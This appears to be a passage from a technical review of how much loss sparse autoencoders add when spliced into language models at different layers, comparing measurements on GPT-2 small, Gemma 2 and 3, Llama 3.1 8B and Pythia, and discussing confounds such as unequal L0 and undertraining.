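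SAEs on early layers needed noticeably more training tokens to converge. In a suite that trains every layer's SAE on the same number of tokens, the early ones would be further from convergence. This would inflate their delta loss and make the measured profile across layers flatter than that of fully trained SAEs.

OpenAI chose a layer to study by the qualities of its SAE and latents, not by low delta loss. Latents in early layers were easier to describe as simple token patterns. Latents in later layers were better at picking out known concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and each affected fewer of the possible next tokens. In early tests, however, SAEs on the last layer seemed qualitatively worse than those on layer 8. Gao and colleagues therefore used layer 8, three quarters of the way through the network, for the rest of their GPT-2 small experiments, though they released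 SAEs for the other layers too. The example code in *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, a repackaged version of the release, loads the SAE for the residual stream after the final layer.

### Good reconstructions of the first token, bad predictions

Gao and colleagues also looked at the first token of each text separately. In GPT-2 small, its norm is more than ten times that of later tokens, except in the early layers and the final one. Where the norm is this large, the first token has a lower normalized error than later tokens, but splicing harms the prediction at that position significantly more than at later ones.

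A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first token's vector has a part of length 100 that is the same in every text, and a part of length 10, at right angles to it, that identifies the token. An SAE that reproduces only the shared part has a squared error of 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. But the later layers then receive no information about which token came first, so the model can predict the second only from general token frequencies.

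Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component mainly serves attention at later positions, where heads direct spare attention to the first token. It would then affect the loss on other tokens but not the prediction at the first position. They think the final layer may subtract it when the model turns to predicting the next token. This hypothesis fits their curves, but they did not test it separately.

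If splicing raised the loss by 3 nats only at the first position, the average loss would rise by 0.05 nats over OpenAI's 64-token texts, but by only 0.003 over 1,024 tokens. With short texts, first tokens could therefore account for a visible part of the delta loss in the middle layers. They are unlikely to cause the high delta loss at the final layer, where their norms are close to normal again.

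Among the remaining tokens, those at later positions were harder to reconstruct. The researchers guess this is because the residual stream carries more features when there is more context.

### Bloom's twelve SAEs

Joseph Bloom's suite consists of the twelve ReLU SAEs from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream before each layer, while OpenAI's reconstruct it after. Bloom's layer 9 is therefore the same point as OpenAI's layer 8, and Bloom's suite has no SAE for the stream after the last layer. At Bloom's layer 0, each vector is only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, which makes it unusually easy to reconstruct.

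GPT-2 small's normal loss in Bloom's test was 3.3 nats. With one SAE spliced in, it ranged from 3.32 at layer 0 to 3.57 at layer 11. A commenter on the post thought the increase was substantial because 0.3 nats is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model with about seven times as many parameters. Another replied that the comparison could only be rough because the Pythia models use a different tokenizer and the losses come from different text.

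One reader tried to replicate Bloom's figures at layers 1 and 7 and found a much higher spliced loss, especially at layer 1. Bloom conceded that the published values might come from a small final batch, but ran more batches and did not find losses that high. Another replication came closer to Bloom's numbers, and the participants suspected that differences in padding and tokenization caused the discrepancy.

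Yin and Yu (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, independently tested all twelve SAEs on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText. Their delta losses are within 0.03 nats of those implied by Bloom's table, including at layer 1, where they found 0.019. The post's summary gives an L0 of 5 in the first layer, but its table gives 12. Yin and Yu measured 13, which supports the table.

Their main aim was to improve existing SAEs. They replaced the ReLU with a trainable ratio of two polynomials and fine-tuned each SAE, keeping L0 within 1% of its original value. The table shows delta loss before and after these changes, as well as the original delta loss roughly adjusted to a common L0 of 60. All losses are in nats.

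| Layer | L0 | Delta loss | Delta loss adjusted to L0 = 60 | Delta loss after fine-tuning | Loss recovered, original SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 19 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 0.036 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 26 | 0.162 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 34 | 0.124 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 44 | 0.141 | 0.12 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
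| 6 | 52 | 0.142 | 0.13 | 0.101 | 98.6% |
| 7 | 59 | 0.153 | 0.15 | 0.103 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 67 | 0.156 | 0.17 | 0.102 | 98.0% |
| 9 | 72 | 0.162 | 0.18 | 0.106 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 55 | 0.211 | 0.20 | 0.143 | 97.4% |
| 11 | 60 | 0.243 | 0.24 | 0.168 | 96.3% |

The original delta loss is small at layers 0 and 1, jumps at layer 3, changes little from layer 5 to layer 9 and rises again at the last two layers. The KL divergence is higher than the delta loss at every layer, by at most 0.027 nats, and varies with layer in almost the same way.

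Loss recovered is slightly higher at layer 9 (98.8%) than at layer 2 (98.6%), although the splice at layer 9 adds about two and a half times as much loss. This is because loss recovered is measured against zero ablation, which also adds more loss at layer 9. Dividing delta loss by the share of loss not recovered shows that zero ablation adds roughly 5 nats at layer 2 and 13 or 14 at layer 9.

### What unequal L0 does to the profile

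Bloom's fixed L1 coefficient let L0 grow with depth, so the original profile understates the rise in delta loss up to layer 9. L0 then drops from 72 at layer 9 to 55 at layer 10, which exaggerates the rise in delta loss between those layers.

How large these effects are depends on how fast delta loss falls as L0 rises. Yin and Yu measured this at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, raising *k* from 20 to 80 cut delta loss from 0.353 to 0.154. For ReLU SAEs of the same width, raising L0 from 55 to 164 cut it from 0.488 to 0.258. In both cases delta loss is roughly proportional to L0 to the power −0.6. Applied to Bloom's SAEs, this rule gives an adjusted value of

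$$\Delta L_{60} = \Delta L \times \left(\frac{\text{L0}}{60}\right)^{0.6}$$

At layer 9, for example, it raises the delta loss from 0.162 to 0.18. At layer 4 it lowers it from 0.124 to 0.09.

The adjustment removes the plateau between layers 4 and 9, where the original delta loss rises by less than a third but the adjusted value doubles. It also shrinks the jump between layers 9 and 10 from 0.05 to 0.02 nats. Apart from the bump at layer 3, the adjusted profile rises steadily, as OpenAI's does at a fixed *k*.

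The exponent comes from one layer of a different model, so the adjusted values are only estimates. They are least reliable for the first few layers, where the rule extrapolates from an L0 below 20 to 60. The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size, since more active latents normally reduce delta loss at any layer.

Undertraining in the early layers probably also flattens the profile. Bloom trained every layer's SAE on the same 300 million tokens, although OpenAI found that early layers need more. Fine-tuning nearly halved the delta loss at layers 0 and 2, which suggests that these SAEs had room to improve, but it helped much less at layer 1.

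*GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for Bloom's suite, suggests that later layers contain more features and may need larger SAEs. If so, fitting the width to each layer would lower delta loss most in the later layers. Delta loss at each layer of a fixed-width suite therefore depends on both how much damage an error does at that depth and how well the width suits the layer.

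### The bump at layer 3 and the rise at the end

The bump at layer 3 appears in both Bloom's own test and Yin and Yu's, so it is not a sampling accident. It seems to be a fault of that particular SAE, because fine-tuning removed the bump and cut the delta loss at layer 3 by 64%, more than at any other layer. The raw squared error fell by only 4%, so the fine-tuning evidently repaired a small part of the error that had a large effect on the later layers. Neither source identifies that part.

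With only one SAE per layer, a large increase in loss could come from a difficult layer or from an unlucky training run. Without the fine-tuned version of the layer 3 SAE, for example, a reader might conclude that layer 3 of GPT-2 small is as sensitive as layer 9.

Delta loss still rises at the last two layers after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced it by 29% to 35% at every layer from layer 5 onwards, which lowered the upper half of the profile without changing its shape much. The fine-tuned values are almost flat from layer 6 to layer 9, but L0 rises from 52 to 72 across those layers, so delta loss would probably rise there too if sparsity were held equal.

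Between layers 10 and 11, the last two, explained variance in Bloom's table improves from 91.1% to 93.3%, while Yin and Yu's raw squared error rises by 58% and their delta loss by 15%. The changes in explained variance and squared error together imply that the total variance of the activations about doubles.

Bloom's layer 11 is the residual stream after 11 of the 12 layers. OpenAI also found that reconstruction begins to improve at this point while delta loss keeps rising. The two suites differ in SAE type, activation normalization and how sparsity is set, so their agreement makes it more likely that the pattern comes from GPT-2 small itself.

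### Differences between SAEs at the same point

Yin and Yu tested one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, the TopK SAE for the residual stream after layer 6. With *k* = 32, its delta loss was 0.114 and its KL divergence was 0.134. They compared it with Bloom's layer 6 SAE, which had a delta loss of 0.142 but is applied to the stream one layer earlier. Bloom's layer 7 SAE is applied at the same point as OpenAI's. It adds 0.153 nats of loss with 59 active latents, so OpenAI's SAE adds about a quarter less loss with just over half as many active latents.

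Several differences could contribute to the gap of 0.04 nats. OpenAI's SAE has a third more latents, avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, and restores each token's mean and scale exactly. The gap is as large as the difference between Bloom's layers 4 and 9, so a profile that mixed layers from the two suites could easily show a step unrelated to depth.

The choice of test affects the loss about as much. On a mixture of OpenWebText and the Pile, a more varied dataset, Yin and Yu report a delta loss of 0.180 for Bloom's layer 6 SAE and 0.136 for OpenAI's. Both are higher than on OpenWebText alone. Part of the increase for Bloom's SAE may come from its placement, because Yin and Yu describe splicing it in after layer 6, one layer later than where it was trained.

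OpenAI's 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE is at the same relative depth as Bloom's layer 10 SAE in GPT-2 small, which is trained on the stream after 10 of the 12 layers. Delta loss there is 0.211, higher than at any earlier layer. If delta loss varies with depth in a similar way in GPT-4, an SAE of the same size and sparsity in the middle of the model would increase the loss less than OpenAI's does. Gao and colleagues report no GPT-4 SAE at another depth, so their results can't test this.

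## Measurements on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

In Gemma 2 9B, splicing in an SAE three quarters of the way through the model adds about four times as much loss as splicing one in a quarter of the way through, although both SAEs leave the same share of the variance unexplained. Both are from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 2, which covers more layers and sparsities than the GPT-2 suites. A second suite, for Gemma 3, has the same sparsity targets at every layer. The papers on the two suites plot delta loss but do not list it for each layer, so the numbers below come from other tests of Gemma SAEs.

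### What Gemma Scope covers

Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. For the 46-layer Gemma 2 27B, they trained SAEs only after layers 10, 22 and 34 (counting from zero), which are about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

The available SAE widths limit how loss can be compared across layers. Every layer of the 2B model has SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and every layer of the 9B model has SAEs with 16,384 and 131,072. SAEs with about a million latents exist only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The remaining widths are available only at the middle layer.

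For each combination of layer and width, the researchers trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties. The Hugging Face download page for the 2B suite, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, lists six SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 2, with L0s of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. Counting every sparsity level, the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

All training runs used the same learning rate, so a layer that needed a different one would look somewhat harder to reconstruct than it is. Undertraining is probably less of a problem than in Bloom's GPT-2 suite, because even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, 13 times as many as Bloom's.

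### The published curves

Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They left start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens out of the averages, but the paper does not specify whether the splice still replaces the start-of-text activation. The SAEs never trained on that activation, so replacing it could raise the loss on later tokens by different amounts at different layers.

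Lieberum and colleagues plot fidelity against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of the 2B and 9B models, and delta loss and FVU for three layers of the 27B model. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout the 2B and 9B models, but do not say whether it gets better or worse with depth.

Delta loss could vary smoothly with layer whether it rises throughout, falls throughout or peaks in the middle. Smooth variation is evidence against isolated jumps like the one at layer 3 in Bloom's suite, but a single bad SAE could still go unnoticed at a layer the paper did not plot.

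### A quarter and three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 9B

Neuronpedia gives test results for two Gemma 2 9B SAEs, one at layer 9 (*gemma-2-9b · 9-gemmascope-res-16k*) and one at layer 31 (*gemma-2-9b · 31-gemmascope-res-16k*). Both have 16,384 latents, and their L0 is similar. The table also includes the layer 12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B from the earlier worked example. Depth is the share of layers completed before the splice, losses are in nats, and relative error is calculated from the published cosines and lengths.

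| Model | Layer | Depth | L0 | Delta loss | KL divergence | FVU | Relative error | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 24% | 105 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 124 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 76% | 118 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 444 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 50% | 80 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 149 |

In the 9B model, splicing in the SAE lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 3% at layer 9 and 11% at layer 31. The layer 31 SAE has 12% more active latents, which should reduce its splicing loss, so the gap would be slightly wider if the two SAEs had the same L0.

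Neuronpedia rounds its losses to two decimals, which is coarse for a value as small as 0.03, so the true ratio between the two delta losses could be anywhere from 3 to 6. The ratio between the KL divergences has a slightly narrower range, from 3.0 to 4.6. The late splice is clearly more harmful, but "four times" is approximate.

Reconstruction accuracy can't explain the difference. FVU is nearly the same at the two layers, and relative error is lower at layer 31, where the splice raises the loss more. Relative error probably falls because the mean activation makes up more of the average squared length, by these figures roughly 35% at layer 9 and 50% at layer 31.

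Raw squared error would suggest the opposite, because it is eight times as large at layer 31 as at layer 9. But the mean norm grows by a factor of 3.6 between the two layers, or about 6% per layer, so the squared norm grows about thirteenfold, more than the error does. The difference in harm barely shows in loss recovered, which Neuronpedia lists as 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.99 at layer 31.

Two depths are too few to determine how delta loss varies with layer in the 9B model. It could rise steadily from layer 9 to layer 31, or it could peak somewhere between them. The 2B result can't show which, because the smaller model may have a different delta loss at every depth and its SAE has fewer active latents.

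These results may also differ from the curves in the Gemma Scope paper. Neuronpedia computed the losses on 409,600 tokens, and L0 and variance on 4,096,000. The core evaluation of SAEBench, a benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues, uses the same counts, so Neuronpedia probably used the same set-up. Yin, Yu and colleagues, who follow that evaluation, describe it as using 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, each beginning with a start-of-text token. For the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues used much longer sequences and text from the distribution on which Google pretrained the first Gemma models. Numerical precision is unlikely to explain any disagreement, because they found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers made a negligible difference.

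### The effect of sparsity at a single layer

According to Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench's own SAEs for Gemma are all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so they can't provide the missing depths. They come in seven designs, three widths and six sparsities, with L0 from about 20 to about 640, and show how much delta loss can vary at a fixed depth.

Yin, Yu and colleagues tested and fine-tuned 54 of these SAEs. Their main results include one SAE of each common design. As with GPT-2 small, fine-tuning replaced the activation function with a trainable one and kept L0 nearly unchanged.

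| Design | Width | L0 | Delta loss | Delta loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 65,536 | 1,272 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| JumpReLU | 16,384 | 712 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| TopK | 4,096 | 640 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

These SAEs are barely sparse. The JumpReLU SAE has almost a third as many active latents as the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has dimensions (2,304). The ReLU SAE has twice as many active latents as the TopK SAE and is sixteen times as wide, yet it adds the same loss. Fine-tuning halved the ReLU SAE's delta loss but did not change that of the other two.

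The JumpReLU SAE has the same design, width and layer as the Gemma Scope SAE in the previous table. Between them, L0 rises from 80 to 712 and delta loss falls from 0.11 to 0.016 nats, by a factor of seven. That is more than the difference between the two depths in Gemma 2 9B. If a power law connects the two points, its exponent is

$$\frac{\ln(0.016/0.11)}{\ln(712/80)} \approx -0.9$$

The slope of −0.9 is steeper than the −0.6 estimated earlier from Pythia-160M. Neither figure is precise for Gemma, because the −0.9 comes from two SAEs that were trained differently and covers a far wider range of L0 than most comparisons need, and the −0.6 comes from another model. Together they give a rough range for correcting for differences in L0.

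### How default SAEs can create a false peak

Neuronpedia shows one Gemma Scope SAE per layer and width by default. A profile built from these defaults would compare SAEs with quite different L0s. For the default SAEs with 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 105 at layer 0, 141 at layer 2 and 68 at layer 5. L0 stays between 68 and about 80 at the later layers in the table below, where the values for layers 8 and 19 also come from Neuronpedia.

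The last column gives the estimated change in delta loss from these differences alone, relative to an SAE at the same layer with an L0 of 80. The smaller change in each row comes from an exponent of −0.6 and the larger from −0.9.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Default L0 | Estimated shift in delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | −15% to −22% |
| 2 | 141 | −29% to −40% |
| 5 | 68 | +10% to +16% |
| 8 | 71 | +7% to +11% |
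| 12 | 80 | none |
| 16 | 78 | +2% |
| 19 | 73 | +6% to +9% |

Even if every layer had the same delta loss at equal L0, the defaults would show a dip at layer 2 and a peak at layer 5, where delta loss would be 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as at layer 2. From layer 5 to layer 19, this distortion is at most about 16%, so the defaults are much safer to compare there.

None of the available SAEs at layer 2 has an L0 between 53 and 141, so the best way to estimate the delta loss at a matched L0 of 80 would be to interpolate between the losses of those two SAEs on logarithmic axes. The default SAE has an L0 of 141, perhaps because that is the closest available to 100.

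In Gemma 2 9B, the defaults could reverse the ranking of two layers. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 20-gemmascope-res-16k*, the default SAEs all have a width of 16,384, but their nominal L0 is 100 at layer 9, 68 at layer 20 and 114 at layer 31. Suppose a layer 20 SAE with 114 active latents would add 0.10 nats, less than the 0.12 measured at layer 31. With 68 active latents, it would add 0.14 to 0.16 nats. The profile would then appear to peak in the middle, even though delta loss at equal L0 rises with depth. The 0.10 is hypothetical, and the true value could be higher than 0.12.

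The bias can go in the opposite direction at another width. Among the 9B SAEs with 131,072 latents, the default L0 is 41 on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* and 92 on its *gemma-2-9b · 31-gemmascope-res-131k*. The lower L0 at layer 0 would raise the delta loss there by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 relative to layer 31, so a profile built from these defaults would understate any rise in delta loss with depth.

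### Negative delta loss in an instruction-tuned model

Lieberum and colleagues also spliced SAEs into the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs trained on this model, which exist for layers 9, 20 and 31, with SAEs trained on the base model. On 1,024 responses that the tuned model generated, the base-model SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than those trained on the tuned model.

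The gap in FVU was larger. The researchers suggest that tuning adds some chat-specific features that the base-model SAEs miss but that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, this is another reason two SAEs can differ in FVU but degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts.

Splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss on the users' prompts, giving a negative delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning does not train the model to predict what users write, so its normal predictions on that text are not especially good and a splice can accidentally improve them. A depth profile for a chat model is therefore easier to interpret on the model's own responses. KL divergence is a useful check because it is never negative.

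### Gemma Scope 2 and shared sparsity targets

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second suite that removes most of the mismatch in L0. The suite covers Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It was released in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page.

The first suite penalized every active latent equally, so the final L0 depended on how useful extra latents were at each layer. The new training instead penalizes the squared distance from a chosen target *T*. With *n* for the number of active latents and λ for the strength of the penalty, the training loss is

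$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(n-T)^2$$

The penalty vanishes at the target and grows in both directions. It does not force L0 to equal *T* exactly. If one more latent would reduce the squared error by *g*, training balances that gain against the slope of the penalty, which gives

$$n \approx T\left(1+\frac{g}{4\lambda}\right)$$

An SAE therefore tends to settle above its target, and further above it at layers where extra latents are more useful. This simplified calculation treats *n* as continuous, but it shows why a careful comparison should still measure L0. Names in the first suite include the measured average, but Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the instruction-tuned models, uses labels such as "l0_small" instead.

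Every layer has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at L0 targets of 10 and 100. Measuring them all would give four depth profiles per model, one for each combination of width and target. Comparing the two targets would also show how steeply delta loss falls as L0 rises at each layer, so one could correct for small mismatches in L0 without borrowing an exponent from elsewhere.

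A more detailed set covers four depths, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. In Gemma 3 1B these are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. The targets are 10, 50 and 150, and the widths range from about 16,000 to a million latents. For one combination of width and target, the release also includes SAEs trained from different random starting points, which a researcher could use to estimate how much delta loss varies between training runs.

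McDougall and colleagues test the SAEs much as Lieberum and colleagues did, with the same number and length of sequences. They plot fidelity against sparsity for residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 3 1B and conclude that a higher L0 and a greater width both improve fidelity. They draw no conclusion about how delta loss changes with layer. As with Gemma 2, they find that residual-stream SAEs add more loss than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU is roughly the same.

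Other changes in training make it risky to combine the two suites in one profile. The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. This can somewhat reduce the accuracy of the full SAE. An additional penalty on frequent latents eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens, while the first suite contains a cluster of very frequent ones. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few SAEs on the model's output as well as on reconstruction, and these should be kept separate from the others in comparisons between layers.

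### How a shared budget is divided between layers

Gemma Scope 2 also includes models that reconstruct activations at several layers at once. One type, the crosscoder, has a single set of latents for four layers of the residual stream. Each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the reconstruction of that layer and any later ones. The layers share one budget of active latents, so training can give some layers more active latents than others.

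McDougall and colleagues report that in their multi-layer models the allocation rises through the network and drops near the end. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, trained with a fixed L1 coefficient, showed a similar pattern in L0. Norm growth partly explained the pattern in Bloom's SAEs, but it is less likely to explain the one in the multi-layer models because McDougall and colleagues scale each layer's activations separately before training.

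The pattern suggests that activations in later layers, except near the end, need more latents for a good reconstruction. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that reads from an early layer can also help reconstruct later ones. The researchers also mention the pattern only in passing, without figures. If later layers do need more latents, their SAEs have a harder task at equal L0, which would explain part of any rise in delta loss.

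## Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia

Splicing in an SAE halfway through Llama 3.1 8B adds 0.162 nats of loss, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 15%. The SAE comes from Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs with the same target L0 at all 32 layers. Researchers have also trained SAEs at nearly every layer of several Pythia models, but mostly to test new kinds of SAE. They discuss averages over layers more than results for individual layers.

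### One sparsity target for all 32 layers

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained two residual-stream SAEs after every layer, one with 32,768 latents (8 times the stream's 4,096 dimensions) and one with 131,072 (32 times). It used the same learning rate for all the SAEs and trained them on SlimPajama, a cleaned mixture of web pages, code, books and papers, in documents of at most 1,024 tokens.

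The SAEs use TopK during training. The researchers start with *k* at 4,096 and lower it to 50 over the first tenth of the training steps, which keeps latents from being inactive early on. After training, they replace TopK with a threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average. This change barely affected L0 or squared error on the 32 narrower residual-stream SAEs.

The evaluation covers 50 million held-out tokens, about 24 times as many as the main Gemma Scope tests, so random variation in the test text should be negligible. Chance differences between training runs remain. Width and target L0 are the same at every layer, which makes the plot of delta loss close to a controlled depth profile. However, He and colleagues use the plot to compare SAE designs and widths, and do not discuss how delta loss changes with depth. They quote a value only for layer 15. They also plot explained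 variance, but in the uncentred form.

The threshold could still distort the profile, because it fixes L0 only on text like the training data. On documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and squared error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Based on the slopes estimated earlier for Pythia and Gemma, a 10% rise in L0 at one layer would lower that layer's delta loss by roughly 6% to 8%.

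The other is the begin-of-text token, which He and colleagues place before every document but leave out of SAE training. If the evaluation splices this token too, its massive activations could raise the loss at most layers but not at layer 31, because the last sublayer removes them in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The loss could then drop at the final layer for a reason unrelated to ordinary tokens.

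### Layers 7, 15 and 23

He and colleagues look more closely at layers 7, 15 and 23, which are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. At these layers, TopK SAEs with an L0 of 50 matched or beat ReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 150 on both explained variance and delta loss. At the same L0, the wider SAEs also did better than the narrower ones.

The SAE's design therefore affects delta loss about as much as tripling L0, which roughly halves it by the −0.6 rule from Pythia-160M.

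One finding by He and colleagues seems to conflict with Gemma Scope. Averaged over the suite, they judge the residual-stream SAEs generally better than those on attention and MLP outputs, whereas in both Gemma suites the residual-stream SAEs added more loss. They suggest that several layers may write parts of the same feature, so one sublayer's output contains only a fragment of it and is harder to decompose. But their judgement combines L0, explained variance and delta loss. L0 is the same at every site by design, and uncentred explained variance is inflated at sites with a large mean activation, so the residual-stream SAEs could score better on explained variance and still have the higher delta loss.

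### The midpoint of Llama and the midpoint of Gemma

The value of 0.162 nats belongs to the wider SAE at layer 15. It is higher than the 0.11 nats measured at the midpoint of Gemma 2 2B, but the Gemma SAE has about 80 active latents. Reducing its L0 to 50 would raise its delta loss to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.17 nats:

$$0.11 \times \left(\frac{80}{50}\right)^{0.6} \approx 0.15, \qquad 0.11 \times \left(\frac{80}{50}\right)^{0.9} \approx 0.17$$

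The two midpoints then look about equally sensitive. That may be a coincidence, since the Llama SAE has eight times as many latents and the tests used different text.

### What changes after instruction tuning

He and colleagues also tested all 64 residual-stream SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining them. They used text from about 4,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. At layer 15, the wider SAE added 0.090 nats to the loss, just over half of what it added in the base model at the same L0.

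The SAE was trained on the base model, so a better fit is unlikely to explain the lower figure. He and colleagues attribute it to the task, which they think is more robust to the splice. If the Llama average includes users' turns, which make up half of each conversation, they could also pull it down. In Gemma 2 9B, a splice sometimes improved the tuned model's predictions of users' prompts.

Only the two SAEs at layer 31 failed to transfer. At the other 31 layers, neither delta loss nor L0 got significantly worse. Both widths failed at layer 31, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely cause. He et al. do not identify the cause. It may be that the stream after layer 31 mostly encodes the next-token prediction, because it goes straight into the final normalization and the output scores, and instruction tuning deliberately changes that prediction. The comparable Gemma test covered only layers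 9, 20 and 31 of 42, which are too far from the output to show the same failure.

This result makes the final layer a poor choice for reusing base-model SAEs on a chat model. Because it concerns a change of model, it does not imply a high delta loss at layer 31 of the base model.

### Pythia with 32 active latents per token

The most complete set of Pythia SAEs comes from Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They mainly studied a single SAE trained on the activations of every layer. As baselines, they trained ordinary SAEs on individual layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have 6, 12 and 24 layers.

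All the baselines use TopK with *k* = 32, so sparsity is equal across layers and models. They have 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768, 49,152 and 65,536 latents in the three models. They trained on a billion tokens, a hundred times as many as most of the SAEs in the February 2026 Pythia log, so undertraining should be much less of a problem.

Lawson and colleagues tested each SAE on activations from its own layer and from the others. Each did best on its own layer, so splicing an SAE into the wrong layer adds extra loss. This is a particular risk with suites that number layers differently. The shared SAE performed about as well as the matching single-layer SAE and varied less from layer to layer.

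The comparison leaves out the last layer. Lawson and colleagues argue that activations there represent only the model's next-token predictions and are structured differently from earlier ones, which could distort comparisons. In GPT-2 small, delta loss is highest in the last two layers, so a profile that omits the last layer may miss the steepest part of the rise.

The reported FVU for Pythia-410M changes sharply between the SAEs at layers 4 and 5. In the Pythia log, the model's variance collapses onto one or two directions between these layers. The jump in FVU probably reflects this collapse more than any change in how well the SAEs capture ordinary tokens.

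### Averages that hide the profile

Lawson and colleagues trained the shared SAEs on eight models, all with *k* = 32 and 64 latents per dimension. They report the delta loss from splicing these SAEs in at one layer, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Mean FVU | Mean delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
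| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest delta loss despite having the worst reconstruction, while GPT-2 small has the second-highest delta loss and one of the best reconstructions. The models use different tokenizers, which makes small differences in loss between families hard to interpret, but these gaps are large. FVU is evidently no better at ranking models by delta loss than at ranking layers. The Gemma SAE improved more slowly in training than the others and still had the highest delta loss after about 2.5 billion tokens.

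One or two layers can also account for most of an average. Lawson and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 small is more than five times the 0.13-nat average of Joseph Bloom's twelve single-layer SAEs. Part of the gap may come from the stream after the last layer, which Lawson and colleagues include but Bloom's suite does not cover.

Their experiments give some reason to distrust the last layer's results. With *k* held at 32, widening the shared SAE generally reduced delta loss, except at the last layer. In Pythia-70M, the last layer's FVU rose when more latents were dead. The researchers attribute this to the part of the training loss that revives dead latents. The main loss is FVU, which puts layers on a similar scale, but the revival term uses raw squared error and so depends heavily on the last layer, where activations are largest. Norm growth can therefore interfere with training even though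 the main loss corrects for it.

Delta loss needs a second check because it can fall without the reconstruction becoming more faithful. In a variation on these SAEs, the researchers applied a tuned lens to each activation before encoding it and reversed the lens after decoding. A tuned lens is a learned linear map from one layer's activations to the final layer's. In Pythia-70M, this variation lowered average delta loss, which even became negative at large widths or values of *k*, but it did not improve the KL divergence.

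### Layer groups and joint splices

In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers. As baselines, they used a separate JumpReLU SAE with 6,144 latents for each of the first 11 of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. They omitted the last layer because its activations point in very different directions from those of all the other layers.

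These baselines are less suitable for a depth profile than those of Lawson and colleagues. Ghilardi and colleagues gave every layer the same sparsity penalty and did not normalize the activations, so L0 can drift with depth, as it does in Bloom's suite. They also measure loss recovered, whose baseline can change with depth in Pythia. A later version avoids the drift in L0 by using TopK SAEs with *k* = 128 and 16 latents per dimension, on Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, but it averages the change in loss over layers because it aims to measure how much quality is lost by sharing an SAE.

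*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B. Its ordinary SAEs have 65,536 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, with *k* set to 40, 80, 160 or 320 at all four layers. The losses it reports are for splicing SAEs into all four layers together.

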